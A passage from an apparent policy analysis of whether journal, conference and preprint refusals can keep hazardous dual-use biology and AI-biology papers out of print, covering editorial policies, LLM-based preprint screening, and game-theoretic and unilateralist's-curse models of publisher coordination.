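Three of the five refused papers described here were published elsewhere: the smallpox manuscript, the horsepox paper and Huang's embryo study. That is similar to the rate for ordinary rejected papers, but five cases selected by publicity cannot support an estimate. The two cases that come from an editor's recollection are less prone to this selection bias, because an editor can remember a refusal whether or not the paper is later published. One of those two papers was published and the other, as far as anyone has reported, was not. If a few dozen journals counted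 their security refusals in confidence and then searched for the papers, as researchers have done for ordinary rejections, the results would be far more informative than the famous cases.

Other hidden cases would show refused papers being published after all. An author may publish a paper elsewhere after a security refusal without mentioning the first journal, and if no reader objects, nobody will connect the paper with the refusal. These papers are easier to find than abandoned ones because they are in print, but only for someone who knows what the first journal refused.

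Other dangerous papers are never refused because no editor notices the danger, so they don't affect how often refusals fail. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* suggests that experts may flag so few studies because relatively few scientists are aware that their work could be misused. Harris cites British researchers who held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about it. Such unnoticed papers limit how much good refusals can do, even if every refused paper stays unpublished.

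### Does refusing a paper advertise it?

Some people worry that refusing a paper does harm by drawing attention to it. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told STAT in July 2017 that he was concerned less about the horsepox experiment itself than about the world knowing of it. He said newspaper and magazine articles could reach people with bad intentions who might never have heard of the work. Knowing that something is possible is useful to a would-be attacker, who then knows the effort need not be wasted. Kushner (2019), in *A Pox on Us All*, quotes Evans as admitting that the work becomes more accessible "simply by letting them know it can be done".

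In the horsepox case, though, Evans had described the experiment to the WHO committee in 2016, Tonix promoted it to investors, and Science's news section reported it in July 2017. The refusals did not make the experiment public, since the journals turned the manuscript down in private and the public learned of this from press coverage of the experiment. A confidential refusal reveals nothing unless the author or the editor discusses it. A public campaign against a paper is more likely to draw attention to the hazard, especially if it begins shortly before publication and has little chance of stopping the paper.

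The attention such work receives depends on more than the hazard. Tonix later announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus, but Koblentz remarks in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that no one seemed to take note. A repeat is less newsworthy, and people already knew from the dispute over the horsepox paper that such viruses could be made.

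Publicity also puts a paper's critics at a disadvantage. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told NPR that the horsepox paper contained things he would not have known how to do, but he would not say which, for fear of pointing people to the most useful parts. McFadden could argue openly that the advance was minor, but Endy could not answer fully without helping the people he was worried about. That argument is safer in a confidential review, where the critic can point to the exact passage and the authors can respond or remove it.

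## Which outlets would take a refused AI-biology paper?

A refused paper can still appear if one other outlet overlooks the danger, or considers it and decides to publish, as PLOS ONE did with the horsepox paper. No class of outlet excludes all AI-biology papers. Leading biology journals are the most likely to have a written policy on misuse. AI journals are less likely to have one, and the big AI conferences rely on general ethics codes written mostly with other harms in mind. Preprint servers screen quickly, but the main one for biology turns away some work that journals would consider. In every class, much depends on whether the person handling the paper notices the risk.

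### How many journals have a policy?

David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues picked 400 life-science journals at random and asked whether they had a policy on dual-use manuscripts. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that 155 replied and that 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy. Nine journals had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term.

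Hurst and Bobier (2025) found relevant editorial policies at a much larger share of journals, about half of the leading life-science journals and 22% of the leading AI journals they examined. They chose the journals using two public rankings, Google Scholar Metrics and the Scimago Journal and Country Rank.

Policies have probably become more common, but not by as much as the difference between 7.7% and a half suggests. Resnik's team sampled journals of every rank, while Hurst and Bobier looked only at top journals, which are more likely to belong to a large publisher whose single policy may count for all its titles. The methods also differed, since an editor answering a questionnaire may not know about a paragraph on the publisher's website, while an outside researcher who reads the website will count it.

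The older sample may be the better guide to where a refused paper ends up, because authors usually take a rejected manuscript to a slightly less prestigious journal, and many of those journals fall outside the group that Hurst and Bobier examined. Even within that group, authors who keep trying are likely to reach a journal with no policy. If they picked two of the life-science journals at random, the chance that at least one had no policy would be three in four. For two of the AI journals, it would be about 95%. These figures are rough because real authors choose by subject and prestige.

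### Why a policy may not catch the paper

Most policies depend on somebody raising a concern. Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern* requires authors to disclose whether their study is subject to consideration as dual-use research, but only where relevant regulations exist. The university group imagined earlier, which built a genome model without laboratory work, might have nothing to disclose in the United States, where federal policy excludes most purely computational research. Springer would then order its special review of the risk only if an editor or reviewer raised a concern.

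Asking authors directly doesn't necessarily help, because researchers who have never considered misuse will not report it. Between 2017 and 2019, a group of journals tested a reporting form, the Materials Design Analysis Reporting framework, that required authors to disclose any dual-use oversight of their work. Sharma and colleagues point out that the form offered only a free-text box, with no structure for explaining how anyone had assessed the risk, and left the whole job to the authors.

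The publishers and editors who met at WHO in September 2025 discussed author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They also discussed how definitions of dual-use research differ. With different definitions, two journals can each follow their own policy and still disagree about whether a paper is dual-use research.

Editors also get very little practice. Environmental Health Perspectives, which published Holtcamp's article, began checking submissions for dual-use potential in 2009 and three years later had received none of concern. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) cites research showing that journals lack dual-use training for editors. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Holtcamp describes a Journal of Virology paper on an unusually potent strain of mousepox, a virus of mice, whose technique might also have applied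 to smallpox. Neither the researchers nor the editors had access to classified smallpox information that would have helped them judge the danger.

An editor who recognises the danger may still publish. In 2005 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences planned to publish a paper on how terrorists might contaminate the American milk supply, written to help protect it. The US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal not to publish. It published the paper anyway and argued in an editorial that the public should know of the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer in the end. An author with a refused paper could reasonably hope to find another editor who thinks this way, even at a journal with careful review.

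### Transfers within one publisher

When a publisher transfers a paper to a sister journal, it can also pass on the first editor's security concern. Palgrave, for instance, has a policy on "Portable Peer Review", in which reviewers' reports can follow a paper to its next journal.

The reports passed to the next journal may not mention the concern, however, because reviewers can put their worries in a confidential note to the editor, and the special review that Springer can order is separate from the ordinary one. If a publisher automatically offers a transfer with every rejection, it could recommend a sister journal for a paper that it has just judged too dangerous to print. PLOS's dual-use committee makes this mistake less likely, because a second PLOS journal could consult people who already know the paper.

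A publisher's policy may not cover all its journals either. Around 2011, a working group of the US government's biosecurity advisory board looked at how journals handled dual-use papers. Casadevall, in *NSABB Journal Review Policies WG Update*, told the board that practices varied and that the Nature Publishing Group applied its policy to only some of its titles. At that time, a paper could have moved to one of the group's journals that didn't apply the policy.

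### AI journals and conferences

The imagined group's manuscript is about machine learning as much as biology, so an AI outlet would be a natural place to send it. Reviewers there are used to judging general-purpose methods. The ethics guidelines of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an AI journal, say that most papers describe such methods, while the ethical problems become apparent in applications, and that harm often results from many papers together. A reviewer may therefore see a genome model as one more advance in modelling long sequences.

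NeurIPS has the most developed ethics review of the three large AI conferences discussed here. Its ordinary reviewers are supposed to read papers with its code of ethics in mind and flag anything worrying. Flagged papers go to volunteer ethics reviewers, who each take up to five papers and in 2026 had a main review period of two weeks in July. According to the call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026), they only suggest ways to reduce a risk, and the programme committee alone decides whether to accept a paper. The committee can reject work that grossly violates the code, but rarely does. When it has, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise the paper and resubmit it to NeurIPS. That gives authors a reason to fix the problem instead of taking the same manuscript elsewhere.

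The NeurIPS code covers biological misuse only by implication. It asks authors to consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to harm, injure or kill, and it does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Dual-use research has a legitimate goal by definition, so this ban would not stop it. The code's list of areas of particular concern includes discrimination, surveillance and harassment, but not biology. Its closest reference to biological misuse is a paper on the dual use of AI drug discovery, listed under further reading.

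NeurIPS expects authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse to provide safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Someone planning an attack would simply agree, so this protects much less than managed access would. The conference also asks authors for enough information for others to reproduce a result, but they can provide this in several ways and do not have to post the weights.

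The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its standards from the NeurIPS code. ICML's *Research Ethics* gives reviewers six categories for flagging a paper, none of which names biological misuse. The closest is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", whose example is weapons. ICML expects authors to discuss such risks thoughtfully, but does not require them to deal comprehensively with risks that arise when someone applies a general-purpose method in an unforeseeable or speculative way. This exemption is sensible for a new optimisation algorithm, but the developers of a genome model might claim it as well, since the route from the model to a real weapon would look speculative to most machine-learning reviewers.

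Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the programme chairs, an integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate unethical behaviour, and a violation can lead to rejection. The organisers also keep a list of people who have broken the rules, and may share it with other conferences or journals that ask. ICML can therefore already warn other outlets about people who commit misconduct, but the list would not include researchers who submit a hazardous paper in good faith, because they have broken no such rule.

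ICLR requires authors to read and acknowledge its code of ethics, and encourages reviewers to raise possible violations. Authors can add a paragraph about any problems they see, including potentially harmful insights, methods and applications. This wording is broad enough to cover biology, but ICLR describes the code as a set of principles and does not want it treated as prescriptive. A reviewer could use the code to object to a dangerous model, but could not cite a rule that requires its rejection.

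ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, and its acceptance rate of 27.4% implies about 19,500 submissions in all. Even if the organisers recruited several biosecurity specialists, those specialists could read only a small fraction of the papers, and ordinary reviewers would still have to pick out the ones that needed specialist review.

Smaller conferences often borrow their rules from large ones. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine-learning conference, was inspired by ICLR's, which drew on older codes. A gap in one code can easily pass into the next. A clause on biological misuse could spread the same way if a large conference adopted it.

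### Are regional journals laxer?

Authors refused by a famous Western journal might find a less careful one in Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. The clearest evidence for this comes from a study of 216 life-science journals in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile, all of which met the quality standards of the regional index Latindex. Researchers searched the journals' instructions for authors and reviewers for terms such as "biosecurity" and "dual-use research of concern", and found no dual-use review policy at any of the journals.

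Most journals in Resnik's random sample had no policy either, but 7.7% did. At that rate, about 17 of the 216 Latin American journals would have had one. They therefore seem to be behind, though the comparison is loose because one team searched documents and the other asked editors. The larger difference may be between leading journals and all others, wherever they are based.

National rules are little help in predicting what a journal would do, because most of them apply to laboratories. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research into three risk levels and requires approval or registration for the upper two. In the same year, researchers at Tianjin University worked with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct that also covers how scientists share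 results. Malaysia's biosafety guidelines have no provisions on dual-use research. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* notes that a fair number of countries have no dual-use policy, and that those with one differ in their capacity to apply it.

In *Balancing Innovation, Biosecurity, and Biosafety in Dual-Use Research in the Middle East*, AL-Eitan and Ali (2025) report that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have laws restricting biological agents to peaceful uses, and national bodies to carry out the treaty that bans biological weapons. Yemen also has such a body, but war has hindered its work. Most biosafety programmes in the Middle East and North Africa have concentrated on raising awareness, and fewer than 3% have offered hands-on training. These weaknesses matter a good deal for laboratory safety, but they are poor evidence about the region's journals, whose editors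 may follow an international publisher's policy or none.

Authors must also still follow the rules of their own country, university and funder wherever they publish. If an American group's grant restricts what it may release, the restriction still applies when the group submits to a journal in Cairo. But if the rules that bind the group don't cover computational work, a journal in London will not necessarily be stricter than one in Cairo.

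Some regional journals work with Western publishers. KeAi, a joint venture between the Dutch publisher Elsevier and China Science Publishing & Media, publishes the Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity, which is about preventing the misuse of biology. KeAi's *Special issue on recent advances in biosecurity*, on subjects including AI, has guest editors at two British universities. Protein & Cell, the Chinese journal that published the embryo paper, was with Springer at the time and moved to Oxford University Press in 2023. Such partnerships are common among China's English-language journals, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many regional journals must follow a Western partner's dual-use policy. A partner that only hosts and sells a journal may have little say over its editors, and the policy can change when a journal switches partners.

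The few known cases don't suggest that dangerous papers end up in obscure journals. An American publisher accepted the horsepox paper after its own committee had considered the risk. Obscure journals also bring authors fewer readers and less credit, so authors who believe their work is safe and important, as the horsepox team did, will probably try another well-known outlet first.

### Preprint servers

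A preprint costs tens of dollars to handle, compared with thousands for a journal article, according to Sever (2026) in *The Story behind the Science*. That pays for only a light check. Sever, who co-founded bioRxiv, says the server has always declined papers that might jeopardise public health measures. Some years before the pandemic, Sever also told the US biosecurity advisory board that bioRxiv would decline dual-use research of concern as "better after peer review".

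The screening study by Sharma and colleagues gives some idea of what the server does post. GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of 1,000 abstracts that had been filtered by keyword, using the names of dangerous agents, technical procedures and policy terms. The model scored each abstract from 0 to 5 in three runs, with the criteria in a different order each time, and an abstract was flagged if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion. Of the flagged papers, 114 met at least one criterion for dual-use research of concern, 142 met at least one for pandemic potential, and 53 met at least one of five criteria on practical detail that the researchers devised themselves. Only 13 papers were flagged in all three groups.

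The scores do reflect subject matter to some extent, since random samples of 500 arXiv papers and 500 bioRxiv papers that the filter had removed scored close to zero on average. The evidence that scores are consistent between runs was weaker. Consistency was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. Eight of the 17 criteria reached the 0.67 needed for tentative conclusions, but none reached the 0.8 needed for reliable ones.

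The disagreement between models is even more worrying. Another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave the filtered preprints an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16, about six times as much. With a different model, the researchers might have flagged far fewer than 232 papers. Nobody can tell which model was more accurate unless experts check a good number of the abstracts.

The study is least informative about AI-biology papers. A manuscript on a genome model might not name a dangerous agent in its title or abstract, and the filter would then discard it before it reached GPT-4.1. The riskiest material might be in the methods, the code or the weights, none of which the researchers examined. They also looked only at preprints that bioRxiv had posted, so the results can't show how many the server declined. Screeners may have already considered and resolved concerns about some of the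 flagged papers.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, bioRxiv excluded all purely computational predictions of treatments for the disease, rather than judging each paper individually. Sever recalls that the server was receiving suspect computational papers predicting that alternative medicines would work, and that the team feared people would rush to buy ordinary drugs. One eminent biologist called the team "wimps", but scientists and clinicians generally approved, noting that serious researchers would provide supporting laboratory work.

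This decision shows that a preprint server can refuse a whole class of work, including computational work, and keep its standing with scientists. The rule was easy to apply because a screener can quickly tell whether a paper predicts a treatment and includes any experiments. It was aimed at unreliable claims, which an experiment could make more trustworthy. But experiments confirming that a dangerous biological model's designs work would make the paper more useful to an attacker. A ban on all purely computational biology would be just as easy to enforce, but it would exclude a large amount of harmless research while letting through dangerous models that had been tested in a laboratory.

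For dual-use papers, bioRxiv relied on expert judgement instead. Early in the pandemic, its team held a call with editors at Science and specialists including Arturo Casadevall and Marc Lipsitch. Casadevall and Lipsitch agreed to advise on papers that the screeners were unsure about, as Michael Imperiale did later. Few difficult cases came up. The arrangement gave the server expertise that most small journals lack, but the advisers could help only with papers that a screener had already picked out. It did not bar AI-designed biology, since bioRxiv posted the preprint on AI-designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in 2025.

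If bioRxiv refuses a paper, its authors can submit it to another server, such as arXiv, or post a PDF on their own website, where no editor or screener will see it first.

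## Why does a publisher gain little by refusing alone?

A publisher that refuses a dangerous paper loses the readers and citations the paper would have brought, and the benefit of refusing is largely lost if another outlet publishes it. The second outlet might accept the paper because it wants the paper for itself, because its editor misjudges the danger, or because its editor has weighed the danger carefully and disagrees with the first editor. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

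### One acceptance is enough

Keeping a dangerous method out of print is close to what economists call a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the least careful participant. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a community sometimes gets only the smallest contribution to a public good, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, as donations to a charity do. In symbols, a weakest-link good is X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), where X is what everyone gets and each x is one person's contribution. If 19 outlets refuse a paper and one prints it, readers can still get the paper.

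Hirshleifer also described the opposite case, the best-shot good, where everyone benefits from the largest single contribution. A useful paper is like this, since one acceptance makes it available to all. If one editor wrongly rejects a good paper, its authors can submit it to another journal, which protects science from editors' mistakes. But authors can also resubmit a paper that was refused on security grounds, which undermines the refusal.

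The weakest-link comparison is not exact, because a lone refusal can delay a paper and deny it a famous journal's endorsement. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) models economics journals and treats the prize for acceptance as the difference in value between publishing in one journal and carrying on to the next. Suppose a paper is worth 10 to its authors in the best journal, and carrying on down the list is worth 8. If the best journal refuses it, they lose only 2, plus the time spent waiting.

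Fourie uses the model to study submission fees, which some journals charge to discourage weak papers. One journal's fee saves referees' time overall only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that need fewer referee reports. Otherwise, the papers just go to the next journal. With at most five journals to try, a manuscript makes 1.94 submissions on average if half of unsuccessful authors try again each time, and five if they all do. Similarly, refusing a paper on security grounds keeps it out of print only if its authors stop or every later outlet also refuses.

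Even if every journal refuses a paper, its authors can still make it public. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (Bartneck, Watt and colleagues, 2026) simulates authors who work down a ranked list of journals. The last option is an "all-acceptance journal", which takes every paper without review and represents repositories and personal websites. Journals acting together can therefore withhold only the readers and credit that come with formal publication.

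Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a weakest-link good, but that the shortfall tends to be smaller than for ordinary public goods, because someone who slacks off can't rely on others to make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed in experiments that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But a publisher that breaks ranks gets the paper, which gives it more reason to do so than someone who would only save some effort by neglecting their duty.

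### When publishers want the paper

A simple game with invented numbers shows the effect of that prize. Two publishers each decide whether they would accept a dangerous paper. Whichever prints it gains 10 but loses 2 in reputation. If both refuse, each gains 5 from avoiding a disaster that would damage the whole field. If both would accept, each has an even chance of getting the paper, so each expects (10 − 2)/2 = 4. A publisher that refuses while its rival accepts gets nothing.

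| One publisher's choice | Its payoff if the rival refuses | Its payoff if the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |
| Accept | 8 | 4 |

A publisher does better by accepting whatever its rival does, because it gets 8 rather than 5 if the rival refuses and expects 4 rather than 0 if the rival accepts. So both accept, although each would get 5 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refuse doesn't solve it, because a publisher that trusts its rival's promise gains 3 by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for printing the paper or a reward for refusing it.

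If the reputation cost rises to 6, a publisher that accepts alone gets 4, which is less than the 5 from joint refusal. A publisher that expects its rival to refuse therefore does better by refusing too. But joint acceptance is also stable, because it gives each publisher an expected 2, and one that switched to refusing would get nothing. This is an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Trust and information about the rival matter most. In this example, a publisher should refuse if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to refuse.

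With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the reputational damage from printing the paper is below 5 and an assurance game when it is between 5 and 10. Above 10, a publisher loses by printing even without a rival, so every publisher refuses independently. Editors may have been in that position with He Jiankui's manuscript on the gene-edited babies.

The more publishers there are, the harder it is for one to be confident that the others will refuse. Suppose there are ten instead of two, the loss of reputation is still 6, and all publishers that would accept the paper are equally likely to get it. If publishers decide independently, refusing makes sense only if each of the other nine is at least about 95% likely to refuse.

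Experiments with a similar game show how quickly coordination breaks down as groups grow. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) reviews studies in which each player picked a number from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that number and the lowest in the group. In Weber's version, everyone earned 90 cents if all chose 7, but a player who chose 7 lost 30 cents if anyone chose 1. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs but only 18% of groups of three had settled on 7, and at least one player chose 1 in every group of eight or more. Talking helped small groups, but large ones still struggled to coordinate.

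Publishers have some advantages over these players, since they deal with one another for decades and have far more at stake. But the players learned the lowest choice after each round, while journals keep rejections confidential. A publisher that refuses a paper may never learn whether its rivals also refused it, and will see only the papers that somebody accepted.

The payoff of 5 for joint refusal may also be too high. Most of the benefit of preventing an outbreak goes to the public, and a publisher might value its own share at only 1. With a reputational loss of 2, both publishers would then prefer joint acceptance, which gives them 4 each, to joint refusal. They would have no reason to coordinate, and any pressure to refuse would have to come from outside.

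*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence. It identifies conditions in which rivals rush to deploy a risky technology even though the project has a negative expected value, because the winner takes most of the prize while everyone bears the risk. The paper extends this result to gain-of-function research and concludes that voluntary coordination is not enough. That conclusion fits the prisoner's dilemma, but it is too pessimistic for the assurance game, where most of the blame falls on the publisher that prints a dangerous paper and voluntary coordination could succeed.

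Existing models of journals don't settle which game publishers are in. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025), for example, leaves competition between journals for later research. A separate model by Fourie suggests that refusing papers could make a journal's approval less valuable. Readers judge that approval by comparing the papers that have it with those that don't, and a journal that turns away good papers unread raises the average quality of the unapproved ones. Refusing a sound paper on security grounds could have the same effect, but such refusals are so rare that the effect on a journal's overall reputation would be tiny. Losing a landmark paper to a rival would probably matter much more.

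### When editors misjudge the risk

Even if journals did not compete, a paper refused by one could still be published by another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that even purely altruistic AI companies could take a harmful step by mistake if each acts on its own imperfect knowledge. Editors who care only about the public good could publish a dangerous paper for the same reason.

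Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when many people can each take an action alone, the one who most underrates its harm tends to take it. The problem resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. Editors need not be biased or careless for this to happen. Even if they are as likely to overestimate a paper's danger as to underestimate it, the most favourable judgement decides whether the paper appears.

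In the model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person sees V plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. If each of N people independently has a chance p of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

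For a dangerous paper, p is the chance that one outlet accepts it, and N is the number of outlets the authors try.

| Chance that each outlet accepts | After 5 tries | After 20 tries | After 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If every outlet refuses a dangerous paper 95% of the time, authors who try 20 outlets still have a 64% chance of getting it published. Cutting every outlet's acceptance rate for such papers from 5% to 1% would reduce that chance to 18%. But if only one of the 20 outlets improves its screening and becomes perfect, the chance falls only to 62%.

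These figures assume that outlets make mistakes independently, which is probably not quite true. Editors may read the same guidance, consult the same experts or miss the same hazards. Suppose one dangerous paper in ten has a hazard so well hidden that each outlet has a 50% chance of accepting it, while every outlet recognises and refuses the other nine. The average acceptance rate is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous paper is published is just under 10% after five tries and never exceeds 10%. Every dangerous paper that got published would have a hidden hazard, so consulting experts who can spot such hazards would help more than persuading additional outlets to apply the usual checks.

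An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), notes an exception. If the action is so harmful that nobody could misjudge it badly enough to favour it, adding more people doesn't increase the risk. The curse therefore matters most for papers whose danger a reasonable editor could underestimate.

Authors also choose where to submit. In Bartneck's model, a rejected author usually moves on to journals more likely to accept the paper. If the chance of acceptance starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each try, a paper has a 56% chance of acceptance within five tries, compared with 23% if the chance stays at 5%. The model concerns scientific quality, and a journal with lower scientific standards may still be careful about misuse. But authors might look for an editor known to favour openness, which would also raise their chance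 of acceptance.

Authors conventionally submit to one journal at a time, which limits how many they try. At about eight months per rejection, 20 rejections would take roughly 13 years. By then the authors would probably have given up or posted the paper online, or the method might be common knowledge. Most rejected papers that are eventually published need only one or two more tries. If each journal has a 5% chance of accepting the paper, three tries give a 14% chance of publication, so slow submission provides real protection unless the authors have posted a preprint.

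Reforms that speed up publishing could weaken this protection. Fourie notes that faster decisions send rejected manuscripts to the next journal sooner, and that simultaneous submission to several journals would change how papers move through the system. Bartneck and colleagues propose a central store where authors submit a manuscript once and rank journals. Reviewers assess it for all the journals, which then rank the papers, and an algorithm matches papers to journals. In the simulations, this greatly reduced delays and the number of reviews. But it could also let 20 journals consider a dangerous paper in one round instead of over a decade. The store could also pass a security reviewer's warning to every journal, which the present system does not do, so its effect on safety would depend on whether it included a security review.

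Editors could partly correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by being more cautious when many others could publish the same paper. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more favourable the evidence should look before a person acts. Someone deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero. In their example, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and 1 with four. To use this rule, an editor has to know roughly how many outlets are likely to see the paper. Authors don't have to disclose earlier rejections, so the fifth editor to receive a paper may think that nobody else has considered it.

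Scientists, like journals, can release a hazard, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist can do so irretrievably. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the horsepox experiment was a case of the unilateralist's curse, because it takes only one scientist out of 100 to pursue research that the others would leave alone. If each of the 100 independently had a 1% chance of pursuing it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Someone may therefore repeat a risky experiment even if every journal refuses the first paper about it.

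### When editors disagree about the risk

In the model of the curse, the paper has one true value and editors differ only because of errors, which they could reduce by sharing what they know. In practice, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, people often still disagree after discussing the same evidence. A second editor who accepts a refused paper may have seen all the arguments for refusal and found them weak, and may be right.

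*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) shows how deep such disagreements can go. The Australian government favoured publishing a study of an altered mousepox virus, partly because another laboratory might otherwise make something dangerous without realising it. Some critics thought the paper presented only a danger. Other experts believed it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. Researchers at the same institution as the paper's authors argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment.

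An editor's decision depends partly on who they think might misuse the paper. Lewis and colleagues explain that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they may already know an easily discovered method or could work it out themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are many and less skilled, publishing the same method could help them past an obstacle they could not overcome alone. Two editors who agree about the biology could therefore reach opposite decisions because they are worried about different attackers.

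Editors may also disagree about secrecy itself. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments were thought to know it, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff knew that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but argued that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite and fuelled the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. The argument was mostly about who should control such knowledge, so more information about bomb design would not have resolved it.

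Letting any outlet block publication everywhere would prevent a lone acceptance, but it could also block useful papers. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when anyone can spoil a project, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If each of 20 outlets independently had a 5% chance of wrongly vetoing a useful paper, at least one would veto it 64% of the time.

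In a hypothetical set of 100 papers that raise security concerns, ten are too dangerous to publish and 90 are worth publishing. Twenty outlets judge them independently, and each misjudges 5% of each group. If one acceptance is enough to publish a paper, and the authors try every outlet, about six of the ten dangerous papers appear, along with all the useful ones. If one veto is enough to block a paper, practically none of the dangerous papers appear, but about 58 useful ones are lost. A majority vote would judge almost every paper correctly.

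Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. One of the six published papers might contribute to a pandemic, which could outweigh the loss of 58 useful ones, though some of those 58 might have led to vaccines or exposed a weakness in defences. Publication is much harder to reverse than refusal, which favours caution when an editor is unsure. But refusal can prevent other laboratories from checking an alarming claim, as in the botulinum toxin case.

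Editors voting on whether to refuse a paper would need to know what it contains, but sending the full manuscript to 20 outlets would spread the information that the vote was meant to protect. A majority vote also doesn't prove the minority wrong, especially when editors disagree about values. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can respect a group's decision without changing their minds, or "comply in action, defy in thought". An editor could then refuse a paper that colleagues considered too dangerous and still argue that they were mistaken.

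*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, challenges the idea that people should hold back in this way. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that dissenters acting alone have often brought progress. They caution that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so acting alone may have corrected a bias that is weaker in science today. These points are plausible, but they don't show how cautious modern editors are. An independent second editor is valuable if editors refuse too readily, but if they rarely notice misuse, as the earlier surveys suggest, an actual refusal deserves more weight.

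### What can some publishers achieve without the rest?

Suppose 20 outlets each have a 5% chance of accepting a dangerous paper. Authors who try all 20 have a 64% chance of publishing it. If 15 of the outlets agree to refuse it, that chance falls to 23%. But the outlets that don't join the agreement may be the ones that most want such papers or worry least about them. If each of those five has a 50% chance of accepting, the authors' chance rises to 97%.

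Authors who don't know which outlets belong to the coalition and try outlets in random order will receive an average of two and a half refusals before reaching one outside it. At eight months each, those refusals delay them by about 20 months. If the coalition publishes a list of its members, authors can skip those outlets and avoid the delay.

Even then, a coalition of leading journals can strongly influence authors who want prestige. Suppose again that a paper is worth 10 to its authors in the best journal, 8 in the next one, and only 3 in the best outlet outside the coalition. The best journal asks the authors to accept managed access, which would reduce the value of publishing there to 6. If it acts alone, the authors will refuse and go to the second journal. If every member of the coalition insists on the same condition, the authors' best alternative is worth only 3, so they will probably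 accept, and the paper will be published in a safer form.

This depends on authors caring about the difference in prestige. A company that needs only a public record of its work might be satisfied with an obscure journal or a preprint.

A coalition also increases the gain from staying outside it. In the earlier game with a reputation penalty of 2, ten publishers who would all accept the paper each have a one-in-ten chance of getting it, so each expects 0.8. If nine agree to refuse, the tenth gets the whole 8. If an outside publisher prints a series of landmark papers that the coalition has refused, members will be tempted to leave.

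Coordination has better prospects when the reputation loss is 6, because the last publisher outside would get 4 by accepting the paper and 5 by joining. If the others have made visible, binding commitments, it should join. But if two publishers remain outside, each might stay out because it expects the other to accept the paper. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which publishers join and what they can see of one another's commitments.

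Refusing a paper also hurts some publishers more than others. A famous journal has plenty of other papers to choose from, while a new one may need a landmark paper to establish itself. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) found that identical participants don't need an agreement to provide this kind of good, but unequal ones do, and their agreements fail unless those who gain most can compensate the others. With compensation, inequality may even make cooperation easier. This suggests that large publishers should give small ones something in return for refusing, such as free expert security reviews.

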